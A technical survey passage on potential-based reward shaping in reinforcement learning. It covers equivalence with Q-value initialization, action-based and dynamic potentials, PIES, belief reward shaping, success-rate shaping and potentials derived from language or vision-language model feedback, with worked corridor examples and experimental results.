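For agents that keep their action values in a table, shaping is equivalent to a simpler method, raising the starting values. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward. The other doesn't, but its starting values are higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s. Wiewiora proves that if the two have the same experiences, they make the same correction to their values after every step.

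In the corridor, with a learning rate of 1 and Φ(B) = 0.5, the shaped agent starts with all its Q-values at zero. Its first step from A to B earns 0.45, so Q(A, right) becomes 0.45. The other agent starts with 0.5 for both actions in B. It gets no reward for the same step, but updates Q(A, right) to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. When they step into the goal, the shaped agent sets Q(B, right) to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the other sets it to 1. Both values have gone up by 0.5, so they still differ by Φ(B).

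The two agents also behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between action values within a state. Nearly all common rules for choosing actions meet this condition, including taking the best action most of the time and a random one occasionally. Wiewiora therefore recommends that a designer using a table of discrete states set its initial values to the potential and leave the reward unchanged.

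This equivalence helps explain why bad advice wears off, since experience gradually overwrites any starting value. It also means that a potential that is too low can greatly delay the first success. In tasks where the agent must reach a goal, starting values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Starting values that are too high keep that time polynomial if the environment is deterministic, because trying an action lowers its estimated value and the agent then turns to actions it hasn't tried.

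The equivalence fails in two situations that matter in practice. The first is when the agent uses a neural network, because there is no table to fill and it is hard to set the network's initial output to a chosen value in every state. The second is when the potential changes during training. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that such a potential can still preserve the best policy, but no choice of starting values reproduces its effect on learning.

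### Advice about actions

A potential on states raises all the actions in B equally, so the agent can't tell from it which way to go until it has tried a few steps. Advice such as "in B, step right" is more specific. To use it, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give each pair of state and action its own potential, Φ(s, a). They propose two ways of turning this potential into extra reward.

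Look-ahead advice has the same shape as before, with a′ as the action the agent takes next:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

The terms of the sum still cancel along the path, except for −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action the agent chooses. The learned values are Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so each recommended action is undervalued by the strength of its recommendation.

Suppose Φ(B, right) = 0.5 and every other potential is 0. The shaped values in B are 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for stepping right and 0.81 for stepping left. An agent that picked the higher value would step left, against the advice, and never reach the goal. The agent must therefore add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses, which restores 1 and 0.81. This also makes the advice effective from the start, because an agent that has not yet learned anything compares 0 + 0.5 with 0 and steps right.

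Look-back advice pays for an action immediately and takes the payment back one step later:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous s, previous a)/γ

From any step onward, the advice terms cancel except for one that is subtracted for the previous action. That term is the same whatever the agent does now, so the agent can choose by its learned values without a correction. It can also compute the reward without knowing its next action. But the last action of an episode has no later step at which its Φ(s, a) can be subtracted, so the designer must leave that Φ(s, a) out. Otherwise, a person who rated stepping into T at 2 would again send the agent into the dead end.

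In *Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, who also worked on FRESH, adapt look-ahead and look-back advice to actor-critic learning, where one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much reward will follow. With look-ahead advice, the critic learns from the shaped reward, and the program adds Φ(s, a) back each time it updates the actor. With look-back advice, the program leaves out this correction, which they prove would average out to zero.

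They also explain why look-ahead advice is useless for REINFORCE, a method that waits until the episode is over and learns from the actual return. By then the shaping rewards have cancelled except for one term, which adding Φ(s, a) back removes, so the agent learns exactly as it would without advice. Advice of this form helps a learner that updates from estimates during the episode, before the shaping rewards have cancelled.

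In the first experiment, the agent crossed a ten-by-ten grid and had to jump over a puddle along one row. A jump succeeded 20% of the time. With no advice, the agent learned to reach the goal after about 125 episodes. A potential on states, higher beyond the puddle than before it, helped only slightly. A potential on actions, high for those that moved the agent closer to the goal, reduced the number of episodes to 25.

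The other single-agent test was a version of the hill-climbing car that Knox and Stone used. In this version, the car loses reward for using its engine, so an agent easily learns to stay at the bottom. Xiao and colleagues ran each setup ten times. Without advice, the car learned to reach the top in one run. With a state potential that rose as the car got closer to the goal, it succeeded in two. With an action potential that was 1 for pushing in the direction the car was already moving and 0 otherwise, it succeeded in all ten.

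The state potential failed because it discouraged the car from backing away, which the car must do to gain momentum. The advice "closer is better" is wrong for this task, although it sounds sensible. The best policy stayed the same, as the theorem guarantees, but eight of the ten agents never found it. Xiao and colleagues wrote all these potentials themselves, so the experiments don't test their suggestion that non-experts could easily provide such advice.

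They had a similar experience with groups of agents that each had to reach a different landmark. A potential that decreased linearly with distance didn't work. They attribute this to the fact that it gave the same reward for a step towards the landmark from 100 steps away as from 50. They instead used a potential that rises exponentially as the agents get closer.

### A safe potential can still be slow

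The theorem guarantees that the best policies stay the same, but not how long the agent takes to find one. In the corridor with Φ(A) = 0.5 and Φ(B) = 0, an agent that has never seen the goal gets a reward of 0.45 for stepping back from B to A. It has to learn from experience that this step doesn't lead to the goal.

In theory, the ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state. In the corridor, that means Φ(A) = 0.9 and Φ(B) = 1. Stepping right from A then gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, stepping into the goal gives 1 − 1 = 0, and stepping back from B gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The agent no longer needs to look ahead, because every correct step gives 0 and every mistake immediately gives a negative reward.

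Even this potential can fail in practice. In their 2025 paper, Müller and Kudenko tested it with a Q-learning agent on a grid of 625 squares. The agent learned quickly when all action values started at 0, but it had not converged after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1.

The reason is in the first update. If every action value starts at Q₀, taking an action for the first time raises its value only when

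R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

With a discount of 0.95 and a starting value of 1, the right-hand side is 0.05. A correct step that earns 0 then lowers the action's value, and the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. With a starting value of −1, the right-hand side is −0.05, so a mistake with a penalty smaller than 0.05 raises the action's value, and the agent repeats it.

The task reward has the same effect. Many tasks give a reward of −1 for every step to encourage the agent to finish quickly. If the potentials lie between 0 and 1 and the discount is 0.95, F can add at most 0.95, so even the best step brings a total of at most −0.05. With starting values of 0, the agent at first rates that step below actions it hasn't tried.

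To fix this, Müller and Kudenko add the same constant, k, to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode. This changes the reward for each ordinary step by (γ − 1)k. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, lowering all these potentials by 20 adds 1 to the reward for every such step, which cancels the penalty. The constant changes neither the person's preferences between states nor the best policy.

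They tested this on two standard control tasks with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The first was the hill-climbing car, with a penalty of 1 per step and the car's speed as the potential. Of the shifts they tried, the agent solved the task reliably only with no shift or with the one that exactly cancelled the penalty, which worked best. The second task was balancing a pole on a moving cart, with a reward of 1 per step, and the potential was higher the more upright the pole was. Agents with no shift, or with one that lowered the reward per step, learned faster than agents without advice. Any shift that raised the reward per step left performance close to zero.

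These results suggest that a designer who turns people's comparisons into a potential should set the scores' arbitrary zero point to suit the task reward and the starting values.

The shift causes a problem when episodes end. If the designer lowers the potential of every non-final state by 20, the agent gets an extra reward of about 20 for ending an episode anywhere, because the final state's potential must stay at 0. On a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, some agents learned to return to the square where an earlier episode had run out of time. Those agents never found the goal within the 250,000 steps allowed, while others with the same settings learned very quickly.

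If a potential varies smoothly, adding a constant to it cannot ensure that every improvement is rewarded and every decline is penalized. With a discount of 0.9, an improvement from a potential of 0.50 to 0.55 gives 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.50 = −0.005, which is a small penalty. If the potentials are negative, a decline from −0.50 to −0.55 gives a small reward of 0.005. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially with the original score.

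### Potentials learned from an AI model's preferences

Writing a potential by hand takes some expertise, so researchers have begun using AI models to supply it. Müller and Kudenko's 2026 image-comparison system repeatedly collects a vision-language model's choices, refits the potential and trains the agent. After each refit, it recalculates the shaping rewards for the agent's stored experience.

They used small open models with 8 and 16 billion parameters, reasoning that a wrong answer could slow the agent down but not change its goal. The labels were poor, with accuracy ranging from 47.7% to 75.3% across seven simulated robot tasks. Always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, even though it saw every pair in both orders.

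The agent still learned faster with the labels than with the task reward alone in all five tasks where the labels were better than chance. On one of these tasks, pressing a button, labels with 59.4% accuracy were enough to outperform a detailed hand-designed reward. Müller and Kudenko also tried adding a reward learned from such labels directly to the task reward, without the potential form. This worked about as well on two of the five tasks but hindered learning a good policy on the other three.

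They then replaced the model with a program whose error rate they could set, and trained 20 agents at each setting to open a door. Learning improved noticeably once 60% of the labels were correct. When most labels were wrong, agents did worse early in training than agents without advice. But even with every label reversed, agents still learned the task and eventually overtook the unadvised ones, perhaps because any consistent push makes an agent explore more.

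Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, use a language model to break a task into subgoals, such as fetching a key and then opening a door, and to score from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The potential Φ(s, g) for state s and subgoal g is this score multiplied by a constant. They argue that the best policy stays the same no matter how wrong the scores are.

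The formula doesn't quite guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The shaping reward is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), with the same subgoal g in both terms. When the agent completes a subgoal, the shaping reward adds the high potential for having finished it. The next step subtracts the potential for the new subgoal instead, which may be 0, so the reward for finishing is never subtracted.

For example, suppose the language model's advice mistakenly includes a visit to a side room next to A before the corridor agent goes to the goal. The side room scores 1 for the first subgoal, and all other scores are 0. Entering it earns 0.9, and going back to A carries no penalty because the subgoal has changed. The detour followed by the trip to the goal returns 0.9 + 0.81 × 0.9 ≈ 1.63, while going straight to the goal returns 0.9. Using γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), which scores the new state against the subgoal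 that applies on arrival, removes the problem.

Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a three-state task with four sets of potentials, and the best policy stayed the same each time. But the values they report show that the final state kept a nonzero potential. With Φ = 1 everywhere, the best return fell from 0.9 to 0.71. Had the final state's potential been 0, the return would have fallen by the full starting potential, to −0.1. A high potential in the only final state does no harm in this task, but a potential of −3 there would have made standing still forever better than finishing, even at a cost of 0.1 per step.

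They haven't yet shown whether such scores speed up learning. Their one training experiment switched off the shaping, because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. The agent followed the language model's subgoals alone and succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, against 28.1% for an ordinary agent, with three runs of each and widely overlapping margins of error. It never advanced past a first subgoal. The language model wrote instructions like "Turn left to face east again", while the program that tested for completion checked for phrases like "pick up" and "unlock the door".

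### Safe rewards that are not potentials

Some useful extra rewards, such as a bonus for novelty, depend on everything the agent has already seen. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes and colleagues (2024) give such bonuses throughout the episode and subtract the accumulated total at the end. No policy can then gain from the bonuses overall, so the best policy stays the same, but they still influence the agent during the episode.

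In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Forbes and colleagues let the total depend on what the agent does, as long as the actions that are best for the task reward still score higher than the others. For example, an additional penalty of 0.1 for stepping left from B doesn't change the best policy, because stepping left was already the worse choice. No potential can produce this penalty, because a lap now loses reward overall. The method requires knowing which action is worse, but the agent is still learning that, so it has to rely on its own estimates of the action values. These are least accurate early in training, when the agent needs the advice most.

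## Using advice that does not come as a potential

People rarely think of advice as a potential. Someone watching an agent may readily give it a point whenever it steps right in B, but may not know how to score every state so that the discounted differences between scores give the same rewards.

Using the points themselves as the potential can penalize the agent for following the advice. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, describe an expert who wants to encourage one action in one state and gives that pair a potential of 1 and every other pair 0. Without discounting, the shaping reward for taking the action is 0 − 1 = −1, so the agent loses a point. Wiewiora and colleagues compensate by adding the potential back when the agent chooses an action. The expert could instead give a high potential to whatever the agent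 does next, but this requires knowing where each action leads.

Harutyunyan and colleagues let the expert state the extra reward directly. While learning the task, the agent also learns a potential that produces this reward, so the potential changes during training.

### Potentials that change during training

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a potential can change at every step without changing the best policy, provided the designer pairs the versions correctly. If Φₜ is the potential at time t, the shaping reward for a step from s to s′ that begins at time t is

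F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

The agent receives the new state's current score when it arrives. When it leaves one step later, it loses that same amount, even if the designer has revised the score in the meantime.

Suppose Φ(B) is 2 when the corridor agent steps from A to B, and the designer then lowers it to 0.5. The agent received 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on arrival. If it loses 2 on leaving, its net reward for the visit is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2 = 0. If it loses only the new score of 0.5, its net reward is 1.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.35, more than the 0.9 that the trip from A to the goal is worth.

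With the correct pairing, the scores cancel along any path, as they do for a fixed potential. Starting the sum at time t leaves −Φₜ(s), minus the state's current score. This amount changes during training, but at any moment it is the same for every action in that state, so it does not affect which action is best.

An agent can learn the best route even if its potential never stops changing, although some researchers had assumed that the potential must settle first. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. Each time the agent entered a state, the program drew a new random potential for that state between 0 and 50. In another version, the upper limit was the state's distance from the goal, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. They ran each setup 100 times, and the agents learned the 41-step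 route with both kinds of random potential, though more slowly than without shaping.

When several agents learn together, the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, but shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko also tested a game in which two agents could take a safe reward of 5 or try to coordinate for 10, at the risk of getting −10. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. With random potentials, they coordinated more often because the extra rewards changed what they explored.

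### Rescoring stored experience

Many agents store their past steps and learn from them again later. If the potential has changed since then, the designer must decide whether to recalculate the stored shaping rewards. Bahrpeyma warns against recalculating only half of each reward.

Suppose the corridor agent stored its steps when every potential was 0, and the designer has since raised Φ(B) to 0.5. Updating only the arrival scores gives the step from A to B a shaping reward of 0.45 and leaves the step back at 0, which accidentally recreates the plain bonus for entering B. Circling forever then returns 0.45/0.19 = 2.37, more than the 0.45 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.35 from going to the goal.

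Updating both scores gives 0.45 for entering B and −0.5 for leaving it, so a lap earns nothing. Müller and Kudenko update both scores after each refit of their image-based potential. Between refits, the agent learns from an ordinary fixed potential, but each refit changes the rewards it is trying to fit. Leaving the stored rewards alone keeps the original pairing, but the agent then learns from a mixture of old and new versions of the potential, so its targets still drift. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which works better.

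Bahrpeyma also points out that some potentials depend on the agent's own estimates or its current policy. The guarantee then applies to an enlarged problem whose state includes those estimates, and it doesn't necessarily hold for the original task. Harutyunyan and colleagues use a potential of this kind.

### Dynamic potential-based advice

Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, starts from the shaping reward that the expert wants, which is the advice reward f itself:

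γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = f(s, a)

Rearranging gives

Φ(s, a) = −f(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

An action value obeys an equation of the same form: it equals the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows. The only difference is that the reward here is −f. An agent can therefore learn Φ in the same way that it learns Q. It keeps two tables, both starting at 0, and does the following at each step:

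1. It takes action a in state s, receives the task reward R and the advice reward f, arrives in s′ and chooses its next action, a′.
2. It updates the second table with its own learning rate, β: Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β[−f(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)].
3. It calculates the shaping reward, F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), using the new table for the first term and the old table for the second.
4. It updates Q using R + F. The learning algorithm is Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning that uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes instead of the highest value available.

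The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q and occasionally a random one. Φ moves towards the negative of the total discounted advice reward the agent can expect from its current behaviour. Once Φ has settled, F equals f on average, but is higher on steps that turn out better than expected and lower on steps that turn out worse.

Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this leaves the best policy unchanged. By their calculation, the action values under the shaped reward differ from those under the task reward only by the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a). If Φ starts at 0, the two are equal, and the agent can choose actions by Q without correction.

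The method was tested on a 20-by-20 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners, and the advice was a reward of 1 for every step right or down. An agent that received this advice as plain extra reward got worse over time as it learned to keep collecting the advice reward forever. The agent with the learned potential reached the goal much sooner than one without advice. These results are averages over 50 runs of 100 episodes each.

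They also used the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, with an advice reward of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. An episode ended after 10,000 steps or when the pole fell. In the last tenth of training, the pole stayed up for this many steps on average:

| Method | Discount tuned for each method | Discount 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5,115 | 5,115 |
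| Advice added to the reward | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used directly as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Potential learned from the advice | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The third row shows how badly learning can go when a designer treats a reward for actions as a potential. The second row is less alarming than the result on the grid because an agent that collects the advice reward forever also keeps the pole up, which is the task.

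*Shaping Mario with Human Advice*, a demonstration by the same group (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues), lets people advise an agent as it learns to play a Mario game and compare it with an agent that gets no advice.

### Why starting at zero doesn't protect the policy

The two claims made for the method, that F equals f on average and that the best policy never changes, can't both be true. If F equals f on average, the agent is effectively training on the task reward plus the plain advice reward, which is the combination that made the corridor agent circle.

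Behboudian and colleagues, who include Harutyunyan, located the mistake. The original proof adds up the shaping rewards from the first step of training, which leaves −Φ₀(s₀, a₀). But the agent has to choose actions at every later step too, and the value of an action at time t depends on the rewards from time t onward:

[γΦₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ)] + γ[γΦₜ₊₂(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) − Φₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)] + …

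Everything cancels except −Φₜ(sₜ, aₜ), so

shaped Q(s, a) = task Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

Each action has its own bias, equal to its current potential, and starting Φ at 0 removes this bias only for the first choice the agent ever makes. In Devlin and Kudenko's method, the bias is also the current potential, but it depends only on the state, so it cancels when the agent compares actions.

The corridor shows how large this bias can be. Suppose the advice reward is 0.5 for stepping from A to B, and the agent has been circling long enough for both tables to settle. It expects a total advice reward of 2.63 from A, so Φ(A, right) = −2.63 and Φ(B, left) = 0.9 × −2.63 = −2.37. The shaping reward for stepping from A to B is then 0.9 × −2.37 + 2.63 = 0.5, exactly what the person asked for. In B, the agent faces these values:

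| Action in B | Shaped Q | Current Φ | Shaped Q + Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step left | 2.37 | −2.37 | 0 |
| Step right | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that chooses the action with the highest shaped Q keeps circling. Adding the current potential, Φₜ, to the shaped Q gives the true task values, which are 0 for circling and 1 for stepping right. Behboudian and colleagues therefore correct the method by having the agent choose the action with the highest Q + Φₜ.

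They tested both versions on a two-by-two grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a discount of 0.3 and a limit of 100 steps per episode. The advice was deliberately bad, giving a reward of 1 for moving away from the goal. Adding this advice to the task reward changes the best policy, even with such a low discount. An agent next to the goal gets 1 for finishing, but 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.09) = 1.10 for stepping away and coming back forever.

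In results averaged over 50 runs, the original method never settled on the best policy. The agents initially took a random action 10% of the time, and raising this to 30% or 50% didn't help. The corrected method found the best policy.

The earlier experiments used only good advice, so they didn't reveal the problem. On the large grid, the plain advice reward trapped the agent and the learned potential didn't. But F matches the advice only once Φ has converged, so the learned potential might also have trapped the agent if the experiment had run for more than 100 episodes. Bahrpeyma's survey now lists the original method among those with no guarantee.

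### Why the correction makes good advice useless

Behboudian and colleagues then reversed the advice on the small grid, so that it rewarded moving towards the goal. The corrected agent still found the best policy, but it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

Their explanation is that the agent learned its Q values from shaping rewards based on earlier versions of Φ, but the correction uses the latest version. When the advice is positive, Φ starts at 0 and becomes more and more negative. The correction therefore subtracts more from a recommended action than the shaping rewards have so far added to it.

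A single step is enough to see this. Suppose the person gives an advice reward of 1 for stepping right in B, both tables are at 0, and the agent steps right and reaches the goal. With learning rates of 0.2 for Q and 0.1 for Φ, the values that worked best for the corrected method with good advice on the small grid:

- The shaping reward is 0, because the old Φ(B, right) was 0 and the goal's potential is 0.
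- Q(B, right) rises to 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.
- Φ(B, right) falls to 0.1 × −1 = −0.1.

The agent now rates stepping right at 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, rather than the 0.2 it would have given without the advice. If β were 0.5, the rating would be −0.3, and the agent would prefer to step left next time, even though it had just reached the goal by following the person's advice to step right.

Adding the two updates together shows that this is not peculiar to the example. On any step to a new state, the agent's rating of the action, Q + Φ, changes by

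α × (the correction an unadvised agent would make) + β × [−f(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

The advice enters only through the second part, which starts at −βf and averages zero once Φ has converged. Because −βf lowers the rating of a recommended action, the advice at first pushes the agent away from the actions it recommends. This is harmful when the advice is good and helpful when it is bad. Once Φ has converged, the advice has no effect.

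Starting Φ at 0 is part of the problem. The agent begins with no advice in the table, unlike with a fixed action potential, and the correction cancels any advice it learns later.

### Policy invariant explicit shaping

Behboudian and colleagues conclude that it is simpler to leave the reward alone. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q from the task reward only. It learns Φ from −f in a separate table, as before, and uses it only to choose actions. It usually takes the action with the highest

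Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ adds up the negated advice, so −Φ is the total advice reward the agent can expect after taking the action. Behboudian and colleagues also give an equivalent, easier-to-read version that learns from f directly and adds ξΦ.

The advice weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after every episode until it reaches 0. From then on, the agent is an ordinary Sarsa agent and finds the best policy under the same conditions as any other, whatever the advice was. One of those conditions is that it keeps trying every action, so bad advice could still have a lasting effect if the designer has stopped the agent from exploring by the time ξ reaches 0.

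The guarantee covers only the agent's final behavior. Once both tables have settled, Q − ξΦ is the value of an action under the reward R + ξf, so early in training a PIES agent can get stuck in the same loops as an agent that receives the advice as plain extra reward. With an advice reward of 0.5 for entering B, the corridor agent circles until ξ falls below about 0.42, where 0.5ξ drops below 0.21, the threshold for a plain bonus. But the agent keeps the task values and the advice in separate tables, so reducing ξ takes effect at once and leaves no advice in Q to unlearn.

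Knox and Stone had already tried a similar method. The best-performing of their eight ways of combining predicted praise with a task reward adds the prediction to Q only when the agent chooses an action. In a later study of the four most successful methods, it again performed best, along with another that affects only the choice of action. The main difference is that their method predicts only the trainer's immediate response, while PIES also adds up future advice.

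Behboudian and colleagues see this as an advantage because the agent considers the long-term consequences of following the advice. That makes sense if the person praises individual actions for their own sake. If the person praises actions because they lead somewhere good, as Knox and Stone assume, PIES counts the consequences more than once.

### How well PIES works, and for how long to listen

On the small grid, PIES agents found the best policy even with bad advice. With good advice, they learned only slightly faster than agents without any, because this task takes very few episodes to learn anyway.

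The benefit was clearer on larger tasks. On the 20-by-20 grid, again with advice to go right or down, PIES agents took fewer steps to reach the goal early in training than unadvised agents, averaged over 50 runs. Averaged over 30 runs, PIES also sped up learning on an easier version of the original pole-balancing task, with a reward of 1 for every step and a limit of 200 steps. The corrected form of dynamic potential-based advice did worse than PIES on both tasks.

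These results don't show whether PIES makes as much use of good advice as the original, uncorrected method, because Behboudian and colleagues compared it only with the corrected method and with agents that had no advice. On the two larger tasks, they also gave only good advice.

The harder problem is choosing C. Behboudian and colleagues tried several values for each task and reported the one that gave the best learning curve:

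| Task and advice | Values tried | Best C |
|---|---|---|
| Small grid, bad advice | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 5 |
| Small grid, good advice | 5, 10, 20, 50 | 50 |
| Large grid, good advice | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 100 |
| Pole balancing, good advice | 50, 100, 200, 300 | 200 |

On the small grid, the best results came from dropping bad advice as early as the tested values of C allowed and keeping good advice as long as they allowed. An even smaller C might therefore have been better for the bad advice, and an even larger one for the good.

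A user doesn't know in advance whether their advice is good or bad, and the wrong choice of C can hurt learning. With bad advice in the corridor, an agent with C = 5 stops circling in its fourth episode and one with C = 50 in its thirtieth, provided the two tables keep up with the changes in ξ. If the advice is good, C = 5 is too small, because the agent stops using the advice after five episodes.

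How long the agent keeps circling also depends on the discount. At a discount of 0.99, the threshold for circling is only about 0.02, so the corridor agent with C = 50 wouldn't stop circling until its forty-ninth episode. The weight on the advice falls steadily, but the agent's behaviour barely changes until the weight is almost zero. The only test of PIES with bad advice used a discount of 0.3, at which advice about later steps hardly counts, so it provides little evidence of how long bad advice would hold back an agent on a longer task.

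The experiments therefore show that PIES can recover from bad advice and benefit from good advice when someone has chosen C to suit the advice. In a later version, a bandit algorithm learns which C to use by trying the options.

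## Setting the weight by schedule, by evidence or by trial

In PIES, the user decides how many episodes the advice lasts, and the best number depends on whether the advice is good. The user can instead tie the weight to what the agent has observed, or have the agent try the advice and compare the returns.

### Feedback that fades

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, had a person train the agent first and then let it learn from the task reward. Combining human feedback with task reward gave better final performance and more total task reward during training than using either alone. Their two most successful combinations change only how the agent chooses actions. Action biasing takes the action with the highest Q + wĤ, where Ĥ is the predicted feedback and w is its weight. Control sharing takes the action with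 the highest Ĥ with probability w, and otherwise the action with the highest Q.

The weight means something different in action biasing and control sharing. Suppose a trainer wrongly praises stepping left from B (Ĥ = 1) and blames stepping right (Ĥ = −1), and the agent already has the correct Q values of 0.81 for left and 1 for right. With action biasing, the agent steps left if w is above 0.095 and right if it is lower. With control sharing and a weight of 0.3, it steps left 30% of the time, however large the gap in Q. The action biasing weight therefore has to suit the scale of the task reward, while the control sharing weight is a probability and means the same in any task.

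If the person has finished teaching before the agent starts on the task, the weight can gradually decline. This doesn't suit a person who may return to teach at any time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012), the weight rises for states and actions similar to those on which the person has recently given feedback, and falls again when the feedback stops.

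### Fading a potential

A designer can also fade a potential, but the weight has to go inside it:

F = γw(next)Φ(s′) − w(now)Φ(s)

Suppose Φ(B) = 0.5, the other potentials are 0, and the weight drops from 1 to 0 as the corridor agent enters B. If the designer multiplies the old shaping reward by the current weight, the agent gets 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for entering B. The weight is 0 when the agent leaves, so no penalty cancels the 0.45. If the designer instead multiplies the potential by the weight, the agent gets 0.9 × 0 × 0.5 = 0 for entering B and 0 for leaving it.

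A single extra reward of 0.45 does little harm. But if the weight were 1 every time the agent left A and 0 every time it left B, each lap would add another 0.45, and the agent would get more reward from circling than from going to the goal, as it did when the designer updated only half of each stored reward. This could happen if the weight depends on the state or if an algorithm keeps adjusting it.

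If the weight changes only between episodes, the two formulas are the same, because wΦ is a fixed potential within each episode. If it also changes during an episode, the designer needs the paired form. Bahrpeyma did not find this form in any of the scheduled methods in the survey.

Fading the weight limits how long bad advice can misdirect the agent's exploration. It isn't needed to protect the best policy, since a fixed potential already does that. But every change in the weight makes the learned values out of date. In B, for example, dropping the weight from 1 to 0 raises the correct shaped value of both actions by 0.5.

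### Advice as a belief about rewards

A schedule lowers the weight whether or not the agent has learned anything. Marom and Rosman (2018), in *Belief Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, make the weight depend on how often the agent has seen the real reward. The person expresses the advice as a prior, a probability distribution over the rewards that a particular step might give. Each time the agent takes that step, the program does the following:

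1. It observes the task reward, r.
2. It updates the belief in each hypothesis by Bayes' rule: new belief ∝ (probability of r under the hypothesis) × (old belief).
3. It finds the most probable hypothesis and gives the agent that hypothesis's average reward in place of r.

If the task reward for the step is always the same number, μ, the result after n observations is a weighted average of μ and the person's guess, μ₀:

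belief reward = [m/(m + n)]μ₀ + [n/(m + n)]μ

The constant m sets how many observations the guess counts as. Suppose the person guesses that the agent earns 0.5 for stepping from A to B, when it really earns 0, and m is 4. The agent then earns 0.4 for its first step into B, 0.25 for its fourth and 0.2 for its sixth, which is just below the 0.21 at which circling becomes worthwhile. With m = 40, the reward doesn't drop below that threshold until the fifty-fifth step.

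Marom and Rosman proved that Q-learning with these rewards still finds the best policy if the usual requirements for Q-learning hold, including a learning rate that shrinks at a suitable speed. The proof also requires that the rewards for each step be independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and that this distribution lie within the range of the person's hypotheses, not at its very edge.

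An overconfident person can easily break the last condition. Someone who is certain that entering B earns at least 0.3 has ruled out the true value of 0. The belief then settles on 0.3, the hypothesis closest to the truth, and the agent keeps circling. Marom and Rosman acknowledge that the guarantee fails in this case.

The method has a further weakness when rewards are sparse. The advice "B is better than A" is correct about long-run return, but the agent can only check it against the immediate reward for entering B, which is 0. The method therefore lowers the weight of this advice exactly as fast as it would lower the weight of the opposite advice. However, unlike a schedule, it keeps the advice at full weight for steps the agent hasn't tried yet.

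Writing a prior for every step would be impractical in a large task. The person can instead write priors only for the steps that matter, or group steps into belief clusters. Steps in the same cluster share a prior and pool their observations. Pooling builds up evidence faster, but the guarantee then requires all the steps in a cluster to have the same reward distribution. In tests on a gridworld and on backgammon, agents with intuitive priors learned significantly faster.

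### Rewards based on success rates

When almost every reward is 0, it is more informative to count how often a state was part of a successful attempt. Ma, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, do this with the agent's own episodes and no human advice. They draw a random number from a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a proportion, and add it to the task reward:

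shaped reward = R + w × draw from Beta(successes + 1, failures + 1)

They can also rescale the draw to another range before adding it. For a state the agent has never visited, the draw is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After one success and nine failures, it averages 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.10. After ten successes and ninety failures, the average falls to 0.11 and the standard deviation to 0.03. Early in training most attempts fail, so the draw is larger on average for unvisited states than for familiar ones, which encourages the agent to explore.

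A robot rarely visits exactly the same state twice, so the program also counts similar states, counting closer ones more. The published formula for these counts scales successes and failures separately, which loses the ratio between them. For a state with 10 successes and 990 failures, the formula would give a success rate of 50%. The published algorithm avoids this error by adding up the similarities without scaling them.

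Ma and colleagues tested 14 tasks with very sparse rewards, running each method ten times. Their method had or tied for the highest average score on 12 of the tasks. On a task where a robot slides an object to a target, the method scored 132.3, while the same learning algorithm without shaping scored 0.7.

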